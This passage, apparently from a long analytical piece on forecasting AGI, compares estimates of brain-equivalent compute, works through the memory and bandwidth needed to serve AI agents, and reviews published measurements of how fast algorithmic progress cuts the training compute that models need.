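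Yudkowsky's guess is far lower. In a conversation that Byrnes quotes, he says he wouldn't be surprised if people eventually got AGI to run on a 1995 home computer, which did very roughly 10⁸ operations per second, though he thinks getting close might take a hundred or a thousand years. He says a superintelligence could probably do it with a 286, a chip from 1982. Both claims assume that existing algorithms are enormously wasteful, but Byrnes could find no written argument for the numbers. He especially doubts the 286 claim because the chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which seems too little to hold what a person knows. Because the time scale is centuries, neither claim matters much to a forecast for the next few decades.

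Metaculus forecasters gave a much higher estimate than Byrnes. When he wrote, the median of 108 forecasts was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a human-level system five years after its first demonstration, 3,000 times his upper bound. He suspects that many forecasters assumed there would be no important new algorithms. Their question also required less of the system than he did, and a huge version of an ordinary language model might meet that standard by brute force. One forecaster, Anthony Aguirre, argued that evolution had probably brought the brain to within a few powers of ten of Landauer's limit. Byrnes replies that neurons spend much of their energy moving signals along their fibers, which isn't computation. If Aguirre were right, each spike would have to do the equivalent of millions of FLOP.

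### The brain's memory

A chip can only do arithmetic on numbers that it has fetched from memory. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses corresponds to one byte, an AGI needs 100 terabytes of memory. The graphics card in Byrnes's gaming PC can read 1 terabyte per second, so reading all of it once would take about 100 seconds.

He answers that the brain stores far less than its synapse count suggests. Perhaps a tenth of the cortex holds the sort of knowledge found in a language model, such as vocabulary and gossip, and he estimates that this knowledge would compress to about 10¹⁰ bits. At that density, the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes, which the card could read a hundred times a second. In 2024 he raised the bound to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books. That cuts the rate to ten reads a second and exceeds the card's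 memory.

Even if the stored information is small, the brain may need its many synapses to think efficiently. Jacob Cannell, who commented on a draft, argued that compressing the memory would increase the compute, and he expected training an AGI to take around 1,000 graphics cards, mainly for their memory. Sparse connections make the problem worse because each neuron connects to only a few of its neighbors, while graphics chips reach their advertised speed on full grids of numbers. Filling in the missing connections with zeros gives about 10¹⁵ entries, and updating these a hundred times a second takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Fetching only the real connections would avoid the wasted arithmetic but require reading about 10¹⁴ bytes per second, the bandwidth of a hundred such cards.

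In reply, Byrnes compares the brain with GPT-3. If a tenth of the cortex handles language, a thought takes 0.3 seconds, and the whole brain runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, then a thought uses 3 × 10¹² FLOP. He puts a forward and backward pass through GPT-3 at about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so the brain's many synapses don't seem to reduce the computation it needs. His GPT-3 figure covers only the forward pass. Adding the backward pass brings the total to about 10¹² FLOP, which is still about a third of the brain's figure, rather than a tenth. The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that one GPT-3 token is comparable to one human thought.

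Later models support part of each side's case. They do a good deal of professional work with less than a tenth of the arithmetic that Byrnes allowed, and nobody built them by copying synapses. But the large ones take up several times his 100 gigabytes, though they also store more facts than any person knows.

### What a current model needs

Suppose an operator runs a mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, that writes 50 tokens a second for one user. The operator saves memory through quantization, which means storing parameters with fewer bits, in this case 4 bits (half a byte) each.

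- Arithmetic: 2 × 50 billion × 50 = 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s.
- Memory capacity: 1 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 500 GB. The inactive parameters count too, since the next token may need any of them.
- Memory bandwidth: 50 billion × 0.5 bytes × 50 = 1.25 TB/s, because the chips must fetch the active parameters again for every token.

| Resource | One user needs | One H100 supplies | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
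| Arithmetic | 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 0.005 |
| Bandwidth | 1.25 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 0.4 |
| Capacity | 500 GB | 80 GB | 6.25 |

Memory capacity is the limiting factor. The operator needs seven chips just to hold the model, and serving a single user keeps less than a thousandth of the chips' arithmetic units busy.

Serving many users at once reduces the fetching per user, because the chips can fetch a parameter once and apply it to everyone's next token. But each user also needs memory for a KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token the model has read or written so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Suppose the cache takes 50 kilobytes per token. An agent, meaning a model that works through a long task by itself, may have 100,000 tokens of history, which would take up 5 GB. The parameters take up 500 GB of the 640 GB on eight H100s, and the remaining 140 GB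 has room for 28 agents.

At 50 tokens a second each, the agents use under 2% of the chips' arithmetic capacity by the 2N rule, but nearly all of their memory bandwidth. Generating one token for each of the 28 agents requires reading about three-quarters of the model's parameters, or 380 GB, plus 140 GB of caches. Doing this 50 times a second takes 26 TB/s, and eight H100s supply 26.8 TB/s. Long histories also require arithmetic that the 2N rule leaves out, but even ten times as much arithmetic would leave most of the arithmetic units idle.

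If the same chips had 50% more memory but no extra bandwidth, they could hold 92 agents. Each agent would get about 28 tokens a second, but total output would rise by over 80%. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* compares Nvidia's B200 chip with the B300, which has 50% more memory. The B300 produces more output when running DeepSeek's model, but the two chips are about equal after SemiAnalysis adjusts for cost.

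The number of agents per chip thus depends on how fast each must work. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) measures this by replaying real programming sessions and adding agents until the system misses a target speed of 20, 60 or 180 tokens a second. The serving software also greatly affected the results. Nvidia tuned the software for its newest chips, while Artificial Analysis set up older and rival chips itself, so some of the gap between chips may come from better tuning.

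### Why FLOP/s alone misleads

Arithmetic does become the limit when a model reads a long new document, because the chips can process thousands of tokens each time they fetch the parameters. The same is true of training, so FLOP is a reasonable unit for training requirements. FLOP is much less suitable for running an agent, since most of what an agent reads is its own earlier history. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, which routes requests to many models, came from the cache. Multiplying the total number of tokens by 2N would overstate the arithmetic almost sevenfold and leave out the memory that the cache occupies.

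The gap also appears in the world's chip stock, whose capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026 while its peak 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Epoch AI's index measures this capacity by counting how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones (iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). By this measure, Nvidia's GB300 equals eight of the older H200s, a far larger advantage than it has in peak arithmetic.

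The index is a calculation that ignores software maturity. When Epoch AI checked it on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, the GB300 produced about half the predicted output. The workload also matters. Requests in Artificial Analysis' test average about 27,000 tokens, a tenth of what Epoch AI assumes, so a chip could hold the caches of roughly ten times as many agents with requests of that length.

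### Long reasoning and repeated attempts

To compare a model with a person, a forecaster also needs to know how many tokens an hour's work takes. At 10¹¹ FLOP per token, the example model uses 5 × 10¹³ FLOP for a direct answer of 500 tokens. If it first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about 40 times as much compute. If it makes 20 such attempts and picks the best, the total is about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about 800 times as much as the direct answer. At 50 tokens a second, the reasoning takes nearly seven minutes. The attempts can run in parallel, so they add almost no delay, but each needs its own cache.

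If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 88%. Repeated attempts only help if something can recognize the right answer, such as a test suite for a program or a checker for a formal proof. They don't help if the model makes the same mistake every time.

At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain does 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, enough for the example model to write 36 million tokens. An AGI could therefore write millions of tokens for each hour of human work it replaces and still use less compute than the brain would.

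### Trading training compute against running compute

The table shows how much extra training a smaller model needs to match a larger one. Each model is half the size of the one above it, and all reach the same loss as a model of Chinchilla's size. The figures are calculated with the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, using the constants from the 2024 replication.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Running compute per token (FLOP) |
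|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 7.7 × 10²³ | 7.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 8.75 billion | no amount is enough | – | – |

Halving the compute needed to run the model takes only 30% more training compute, and the savings make up for this once the model has processed about 2.5 trillion tokens. The next halving quadruples the training compute, and the model must process another 66 trillion tokens to make up for the increase. A third halving is impossible, because a model with 8.75 billion parameters is too small to reach the same loss with any amount of data. These limits apply to one training method, and better methods further reduce the compute needed to run a model of a given ability.

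A lab can also make the opposite trade, using less compute for training and more for each answer. In the mathematics test that Davidson and colleagues describe, choosing among 100 candidate solutions was equivalent to using at least 26 times more training compute, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute. Suppose, generously, that this equivalence held for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP that writes 1,000-token answers. The lab could instead train a model with 26 times the compute and about five times the active parameters. The smaller model with its 100 candidates would use less compute in total until it had given about 13 billion answers.

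A hard problem that needs solving only once is therefore much cheaper to solve by spending more compute on the answer than by spending more on training. The first system that can do a skilled human's work may be a fairly modest model that reasons at great length. It would arrive earlier than a forecast based only on training compute suggests, but few copies could run at first. It might also fall outside the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, which limits running costs to five times the cost of human labor.

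### How many copies could run

Training takes so much compute that the hardware used for it can usually run many copies of the trained model. Pre-training the example model on 33 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ FLOP. A single copy writing 50 tokens a second would take 63,000 years to use that much compute, so a cluster that finished the training in three months would have enough computing power to run 250,000 copies at once. That cluster would need about 3,100 H100s running at 40% of peak speed. But eight H100s have enough memory for only 28 agents with long histories, so the whole cluster could hold only 11,000 such agents.

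Byrnes points out that raising a competent 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times the brain compute of a year of that engineer's work. Karnofsky put the same ratio for AI at several hundred million, and for the example model it is 63,000. The ratio grows in proportion to the number of training tokens, so reaching Karnofsky's figure would take thousands of times more training data at the same writing speed. If an AGI's ratio were as low as a person's, the hardware that trained it could run only a few copies.

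The same division works for all the world's chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the stock in January 2026 at over 15 million H100-equivalents. This unit, as defined in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, expresses each chip's processing power relative to that of an H100. Together these chips can do about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s at peak.

| Running requirement | FLOP/s per copy | Copies, counting arithmetic only |
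|---|---|---|
| Metaculus median | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 50,000 |
| Carlsmith, top of the mechanistic range | 10¹⁷ | 150,000 |
| Carlsmith, central | 10¹⁵ | 15 million |
| Byrnes, upper bound | 10¹⁴ | 150 million |
| Example model, 50 tokens a second | 5 × 10¹² | 3 billion |

At 28 agents per eight chips, the last figure drops from 3 billion to about 50 million. Newer chips have more memory relative to their arithmetic speed than the H100, so the true number is between the two. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) cites an Epoch AI projection that the number of AI chips will double about every nine months, from 20 million in 2026 to around 200 million by the end of 2028.

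Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, make a better estimate by starting from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, without using FLOP/s. This is the fast memory beside an AI chip's processor, and its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They calculate how many GB300-equivalents could be built with the memory shipments projected for 2025 through 2027, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once. With the most capable models, they get tens to hundreds of millions of agents. Running day and night, these would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, which corresponds to about 33 to 170 million agents, since a week has 168 hours and a working week has 40. For comparison, the United States has around 100 million knowledge workers.

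The same hardware would support about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which takes less compute to run. In *The Epoch Brief* of October 8, Stewart (2026) describes nearly 2 billion as the upper bound.

These are estimates of capacity, and the number of agents actually running would be lower for several reasons. Data centers take time to build, and developers also need chips for training and experiments. In their revenue calculation, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the compute serves paying customers. For the top-tier agents, that share is equivalent to 28 to 140 million employees. At current prices, even this fifth would have to bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, while the leading developers' annual revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it keeps growing fivefold each year. So there may not be enough demand to keep all the agents busy. No single developer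 controls all the compute either, and Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to the frontier labs.

The agents in this estimate are today's models, which aren't AGI. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, calculated that OpenAI alone could run tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks. To estimate the number of AGI copies, a forecaster divides the number of agents by how many times as much hardware each AGI copy would need. If each copy needed ten times as much as a top-tier agent does now, because of a larger model or several attempts at every step, the whole build-out could run about 3 to 17 million copies. Running nonstop, they would work as many hours as 14 to 70 million employees.

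## Measuring efficiency gains from released models

A forecaster updating an estimate of AGI's training compute needs to know how quickly better methods reduce it. Most published rates come from observational studies, in which researchers compare the ability, training compute and release date of existing models. Central estimates range from 1.7-fold to 57-fold a year. Much of that spread depends on which models researchers compare and how much they think extra compute alone improves ability.

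### Holding capability fixed

One approach follows the least compute that has reached a given level of capability:

1. Choose a level, such as a score of 40 on an index of test results.
2. List the models that reach it, in order of release.
3. Keep the first model, then only those that took less compute than every earlier one.
4. Plot the logarithm of compute against release date and fit a straight line.

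Suppose the first model took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a second took 10²⁵ six months later, and a third took 2.5 × 10²⁴ six months after that. The line drops by 1.2 powers of ten in a year, or a factor of 16.

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, did an early study of this kind in 2020. They rebuilt popular image classifiers and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. The compute needed had fallen 44-fold by 2019, according to Ho and colleagues' review of earlier work. That is a 1.7-fold reduction a year, or a halving about every 15 months. Hernandez and Brown also found that a 2017 translation model matched one from 2014 with 61 times less compute, a reduction of nearly 4-fold a year.

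Such results depend on how hard the chosen threshold is to reach. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu calculate in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) that Hernandez and Brown's rate could vary by about a factor of ten between an easy threshold and a difficult one.

Hernandez and Brown knew how much compute each model took because they trained the models themselves. Retraining dozens of large language models would cost far too much, so later researchers have relied on compute figures from developers' publications and outside estimates.

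### Adding time to a scaling law

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted one formula to all their models at once, so they did not have to choose a level. For ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs, they found that the required compute halves every 9 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. That is a 2.5-fold reduction a year, with an interval of 1.4-fold to 8-fold.

Ho and colleagues did the same for language models in 2024. They started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and let both penalties shrink over time:

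loss = E + (A / Nᵅ) · e^(−pt) + (B / Dᵝ) · e^(−qt)

- N, D and E mean the same as in the original law, and t is the number of years since a reference year. The preferred version sets E to zero because the data are too noisy to estimate it.
- A and B set the size of the two penalties, with separate values for each benchmark.
- α and β control how fast the penalties shrink as the model and its training data grow.
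- p and q control how much better methods shrink the penalties each year if N and D stay the same.

In this formula, a year of progress in methods has the same effect as multiplying the training data by e^(q/β) and the parameters by e^(p/α). Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the yearly gain in compute efficiency is the product of those two factors. For example, if data efficiency doubled every 12 months and parameter efficiency every 28 months, the compute needed would halve every 8.4 months.

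Ho and colleagues collected results for over 400 models, 25 of which they tested themselves. They had enough information to use 231 of them, from 2012 to 2023. The loss figures come from two collections of Wikipedia articles and an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and checked how well each predicted the losses of models left out of the fit.

Their preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months (interval 4.5–14.3 months), equivalent to an efficiency gain of 2.7-fold a year (1.8-fold to 6.3-fold). Pooling the ten best versions lowers the central estimate only slightly, to 7.8 months, but widens the interval to 1.5–17.6 months.

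The data are too sparse to support many finer conclusions. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models, was equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute (interval 3.3 to 45.7), or almost two years of ordinary progress. When they removed transformers from the data, they estimated a halving time of 8.8 months, but the interval was wide enough to include no progress at all.

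*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) describes this method as averaging over many performance thresholds. Averaging avoids an arbitrary choice of threshold, but it needs a lot of data and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual procedure to how economists measure productivity, as the growth that measured inputs do not explain. It also objects to using a single rate for all sizes of training run, since evidence such as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests the gains depend strongly on scale.

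Epoch AI later recalculated the interval with updated data and got 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, with the same central estimate of about 3-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still quotes the earlier, narrower interval, as 4.5 to 14.3 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for a range of 2-fold to 6-fold a year, and this narrow range makes the rate look better established than it is.

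### Putting 38 benchmarks on one scale

Loss on Wikipedia articles is a poor guide to whether a model can fix a program or solve a physics problem. On most benchmarks that test these skills, the best models score close to 100% within a year or two. To get a longer record, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

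They give each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty. The predicted score is 50% when the two are equal, and it rises along an S-shaped curve as ability increases. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test. The researchers then relate ability to training compute F:

ability = k · ln F + b

Here k is the ability gained from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, because Meta used the same methods within each family. The average k was 0.168. They then calculated b for other models by subtracting the contribution of compute.

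Among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would take about 6 times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)), so the central estimate of the efficiency gain is 6-fold a year.

The method's weakness is k, which is estimated from twelve models. With k estimated from the Llama 2 family alone, the rate is 4-fold a year. In the Llama 3.1 family, extra compute improved ability less, so more of the progress is attributed to better methods and the rate rises to 20-fold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 differs, and they trust that result less. Allowing for the uncertainty within each family, the range is 1-fold to 50-fold a year.

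They also tried estimating k from a line through all the models with compute estimates. Later models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so this line attributes some of the effect of methods to compute and gives an efficiency gain of only 2.7-fold a year. A regression that includes the release date gives 20-fold, with an interval of 7 to 40. Central estimates from the same benchmark results range from 2.7-fold to 20-fold a year because compute and methods improved together and the researchers have no reliable way to separate their effects.

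As a check, Ho, Denain and colleagues also held capability fixed and tracked over time the least compute used to reach it. Across ten overlapping capability bands, they found rates from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. They call this method quite unreliable and put it in an appendix.

### Catch-up since 2023

Aaron Scher of MIRI thought the simple method deserved more weight. In his December 2025 analysis of catch-up progress, he took training compute from Epoch AI's database and measured ability with Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which averaged ten benchmarks. He used models released between March 2023 and September 2025 and drew a line for every fifth point on the index from 5 to 60, the range with enough models.

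The median of the twelve lines is a 16-fold fall in compute a year. Scher also averaged the slopes on a logarithmic scale, giving more weight to the lines he trusted, and got 57-fold. He rounded this to 60 in the title of his post. After considering other research, his personal estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

For example, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. It took roughly a tenth of the training compute and did better on the tests, so the compute needed fell at a rate of about 40-fold a year, even before counting the improvement in ability. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers. Scher notes that it costs about as much per token to run and uses many more tokens, so it is more expensive to use. When he compared versions of the two models without the extra training for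 reasoning, their abilities were very close.

Scher included distilled models because distillation is one way developers catch up. Ho, Denain and colleagues left them out of their main result, so his 16-fold estimate and their 6-fold estimate can both be roughly right.

### The published estimates together

Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 and 2025 papers, reviewed this evidence in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. His best guess was that efficiency improves 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Unlike the estimates from most of the studies, his is meant to cover all of training, including post-training.

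| Estimate | Models from | Stage | Method | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | 2012–2019 | Training of image classifiers | Fixed level | 1.7× (44× in total) |
| Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) | Up to 2022 | Training of image classifiers | Scaling law with time | 2.5× (1.4–8×) |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | Pre-training | Scaling law with time | 2.7× (1.8–6.3×, later 1.5–64×) |
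| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), main result | Up to 2025 | Mostly pre-training | Combined ability scale | 6× (1–50×) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), regression | Up to 2025 | Mostly pre-training | Regression on compute and date | 20× (7–40×) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), check | Up to 2025 | Mostly pre-training | Fixed level | 10× median (2–400×) |
| Scher (2025), lines | 2023–2025 | Mostly pre-training | Fixed level | 16× median, 57× weighted |
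| Scher (2025), personal estimate | 2023–2025 and the next year | Catch-up, including post-training | Judgment | 20× (2–200×) |
| Anson Ho (2026) | Recent models | All training | Judgment | 10× (2–50×) |

Epoch AI's review also lists a statistical estimate of 3-fold a year, with an interval of 2-fold to 40-fold, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4-fold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

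*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper about governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites efficiency gains ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold. The low end comes from pre-training over more than a decade, and the high end comes from catch-up by models that often had help from stronger ones. The range is wide partly because these are different quantities, so there is no particular reason to use the midpoint as an estimate.

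Anson Ho argues that several approaches are unlikely to all produce rates of several-fold a year by coincidence, which is some evidence against a rate near 1. But the approaches aren't fully independent. Several use many of the same models and compute estimates, so an error in that data affects all those that share it.

### Short lines and uncertain compute

Scher's twelve rates show how unstable the fixed-level method is. In order of required score, from 5 to 60, they are about 16, 70, 11, 9, 210, 17, 26, 17, 30,000, 2, 11 and 6. Most of the lines have five to eight models on them, and the last three have only two each.

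The rate of 30,000 comes from the line for a score of 45, which covers six models released within seven months. The line starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with a great deal of compute. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. As Scher says, nobody invented a tenfold better way to train models in that week. Removing this line lowers his weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold but hardly changes the median, so the median is the better summary of his data.

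Comparing models from different companies can produce an even stranger result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and achieved similar performance with around a fifth of the training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that extending that difference to a full year gives an efficiency gain of 5¹², or over 200 million-fold. This figure mostly reflects xAI using more compute than OpenAI to reach the same level.

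The lines for low scores also start too high. GPT-4 scores 21.5 on the index, but it is the first model in Scher's data at four levels (5, 10, 15 and 20) because he lacked scores or compute estimates for earlier, weaker models. Somebody could certainly have reached a score of 5 with less compute than GPT-4 took, so starting from GPT-4 exaggerates the later fall in compute on several lines.

Errors in the compute estimates tend to push the rate up as well. The method keeps a later model only if it used less compute than every earlier one, so a model whose estimate is ten times too high usually drops out, while one whose estimate is ten times too low sets the trend. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave a rate of about 200-fold a year, partly because the database had mistaken figures for two models. He corrected the errors he found.

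Leaving out closed models can bias the result in either direction, and the available data don't show which. Scher suspects that OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, in which case including it would make the line less steep. Other closed labs may have improved faster than the companies that publish their figures, which would make the true rate higher.

Missing figures for post-training compute are a growing problem. Scher ignores post-training because he assumes it took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for most of the models in his data. If a later model used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, its true total is double the recorded figure, and a measured 16-fold fall in compute would really be 8-fold.

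Post-training can also produce large gains. Epoch AI's review reports that early reasoning models were worth roughly a tenfold increase in compute on some science and mathematics tests. This was a one-time gain, so it can't be compared directly with the yearly rates. The review's only yearly figure for post-training is an informal threefold estimate from Anthropic, which gives no reasoning for it.

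### Tuning to the tests

Developers know which benchmarks people watch and can train on similar data. If later models are better prepared for the tests but no better at ordinary work, every method that uses benchmark scores will overstate progress. Scher's data are especially open to this objection because the index contains recent tests of computer use and other tasks that nobody was training models for in early 2023.

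Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for this effect by dividing benchmarks released since 2024 into those on which at least one major developer had reported a score and those on which none had. Models appeared 0.12 units more able on the reported benchmarks. Dividing the benchmarks at random often produced a similar gap, so the result isn't statistically significant.

Even a gap that small could noticeably lower the measured rate. Under the formula for ability, 0.12 units corresponds to a factor of e^(0.12/0.168), or about twice the compute. If the whole gap had appeared within one year, it would cut that year's measured gain from 6-fold to about 3-fold. If it had built up evenly over four years, it would lower the rate only to about 5-fold a year. The test also can't detect tuning that raises scores on both groups of benchmarks without improving other work.

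Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) give more reason for caution in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, which uses a much larger set of about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated a score near the top of what models had achieved on each of six benchmarks. They fitted these curves to older models and checked them on newer ones.

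On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models that fell under the old curve was within 2 percentage points of the expected share. On mathematical reasoning, newer models kept moving above the old curve. If methods had improved tenfold a year for every kind of task, the other curves would probably have moved noticeably too, though some may have had little room to move because scores were already high. Still, the result suggests that a single rate hides large differences between skills, and that estimating it from mathematics may give too high a figure.

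### Do all laboratories share one level?

The formula in the 2024 paper uses the same values of p and q for every laboratory, so it assumes that two laboratories training models on the same day have equally good methods and data. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this assumption can distort the estimated rate if the quality of a laboratory's methods is related to how much compute or data it uses.

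The measured rate of progress will be too low if the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most data. Their models do well for both reasons, but the formula includes data and not methods, so it overestimates the effect of data and attributes too little of the improvement to the passage of time. If laboratories with poor methods compensate by using more data, the formula underestimates the effect of data and the measured rate is too high.

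Differences between laboratories can make the measured rate too high or too low. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how laboratories with little compute try to use it more efficiently, as DeepSeek did when it came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. That pattern would make the measured rate too high. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, gives an example that would make it too low. It compares Google DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, with Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, two model families that smaller organizations released in 2023. According to the comment, Gopher needed a tenth of the compute or less to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. At 2.7-fold a year, two years of progress would reduce the compute needed by about 7-fold, so the difference between laboratories was larger than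 the trend the formula is supposed to measure.

Whitfill uses a simulation to show how wrong the estimates could be. He sets the true growth rate of data efficiency at 45% a year and varies the correlation between the size of a laboratory's dataset and the quality of its methods. The standard procedure yields an estimate of 16.5% a year when the correlation is 0.5 and 93% when it is −0.5. He warns against taking these numbers too seriously, since they depend on how much laboratories differ.

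He also roughly estimates the real error. In controlled experiments, where the methods stay the same, β is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The rate of progress in data efficiency is q/β, so a β nine times too low makes the rate nine times too high. For example, suppose better methods cut the data penalty by 3% in a year. Achieving the same cut with more data alone would take about 2.1 times the data at a β of 0.04, but only 1.08 times at 0.37.

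The factor of nine divides the growth rate in the exponent, not the yearly factor itself. A yearly factor of 2.7 corresponds to a growth rate of 0.99, and a ninth of that is 0.11, which gives a yearly factor of 1.12. The compute needed would then halve about every six years, and a 1,000-fold fall would take about 63 years instead of 7.

Whitfill calls this a first pass and says the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. One likely reason is that the preferred fit leaves out E, and so treats all of the loss as something more data could remove. This lowers both the fitted β and q, so the ratio q/β may be nearly right even though β looks far too low. Ho and colleagues report that including E doesn't change their halving times in practice. So the ninefold correction is probably too large, but the bias behind it could still be serious, and nobody knows its direction.

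Whitfill proposes running experiments in which researchers choose the methods and the compute themselves. If that isn't possible, they could look for events that changed a laboratory's compute without affecting its methods, such as a delayed chip delivery.

### Two models with the same training budget

Epoch AI also compares two OpenAI models trained with about the same amount of compute, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from August 2025. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

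*OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* quotes OpenAI as saying that gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours to train and that gpt-oss-20b, the newer model in this comparison, took almost ten times fewer. If the 20b model took about 210,000 hours at 40% of an H100's peak speed, its training used 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP. This matches the older model's budget within the accuracy of such estimates.

The newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects. Epoch AI estimates how much extra compute this improvement would otherwise have taken, using the relation between compute and MMLU scores among GPT models that don't write out their reasoning before answering. The result is equivalent to an efficiency gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

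Over the roughly five years and two months between the models, an efficiency gain of 2-fold a year compounds to about 36-fold, and 5-fold a year to about 4,000-fold. By this estimate, matching gpt-oss-20b with 2020 methods would have taken between about 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The low end is about half of Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute.

OpenAI's methods also improved between the GPT models that Epoch AI uses for the conversion, so the models' scores rise faster with compute than they would have with GPT-3's methods. The comparison may therefore understate the efficiency gain. But it could also overstate the gain, because MMLU came out in 2020 and developers had years to collect similar material for training.

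The new model also reasons before it answers, whereas GPT-3 doesn't, but this objection is weaker here than in the comparison between the Qwen models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card lists 20.9 billion parameters for gpt-oss-20b, of which 3.6 billion are active. By the 2N rule, it can process about 49 tokens with the compute that GPT-3 uses for one.

This example makes a rate as low as 1.12-fold a year hard to believe, at least for exam questions, because that rate would give a total gain of less than 2-fold over the period. The example can't rule out a much faster rate for mathematics or programming.

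### A disagreement that led to a forecast

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that Grok 3 and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 drove Scher's results. In his view, xAI and Meta had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Catching up with their models is easier than catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, so he thought Scher should estimate separate rates for the two groups.

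Scher repeated the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16-fold, and the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold. Shah accepted that his claim about what drove the results was wrong, but he still considered the drop in the average large for the removal of two models, and he preferred the median for that reason.

He had other reasons to think the rate was too high. Later models have had more training aimed at benchmarks, and test questions may have leaked into their training data. Reasoning models also do some of their work while answering, so training compute no longer represents all the compute used to get a result. Scher replied that the cost of an answer is usually small in absolute terms, and that for dangerous capabilities what matters most is whether a model can do the task at all. Shah thought the cost does matter for the harder tasks where models are only now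 becoming useful.

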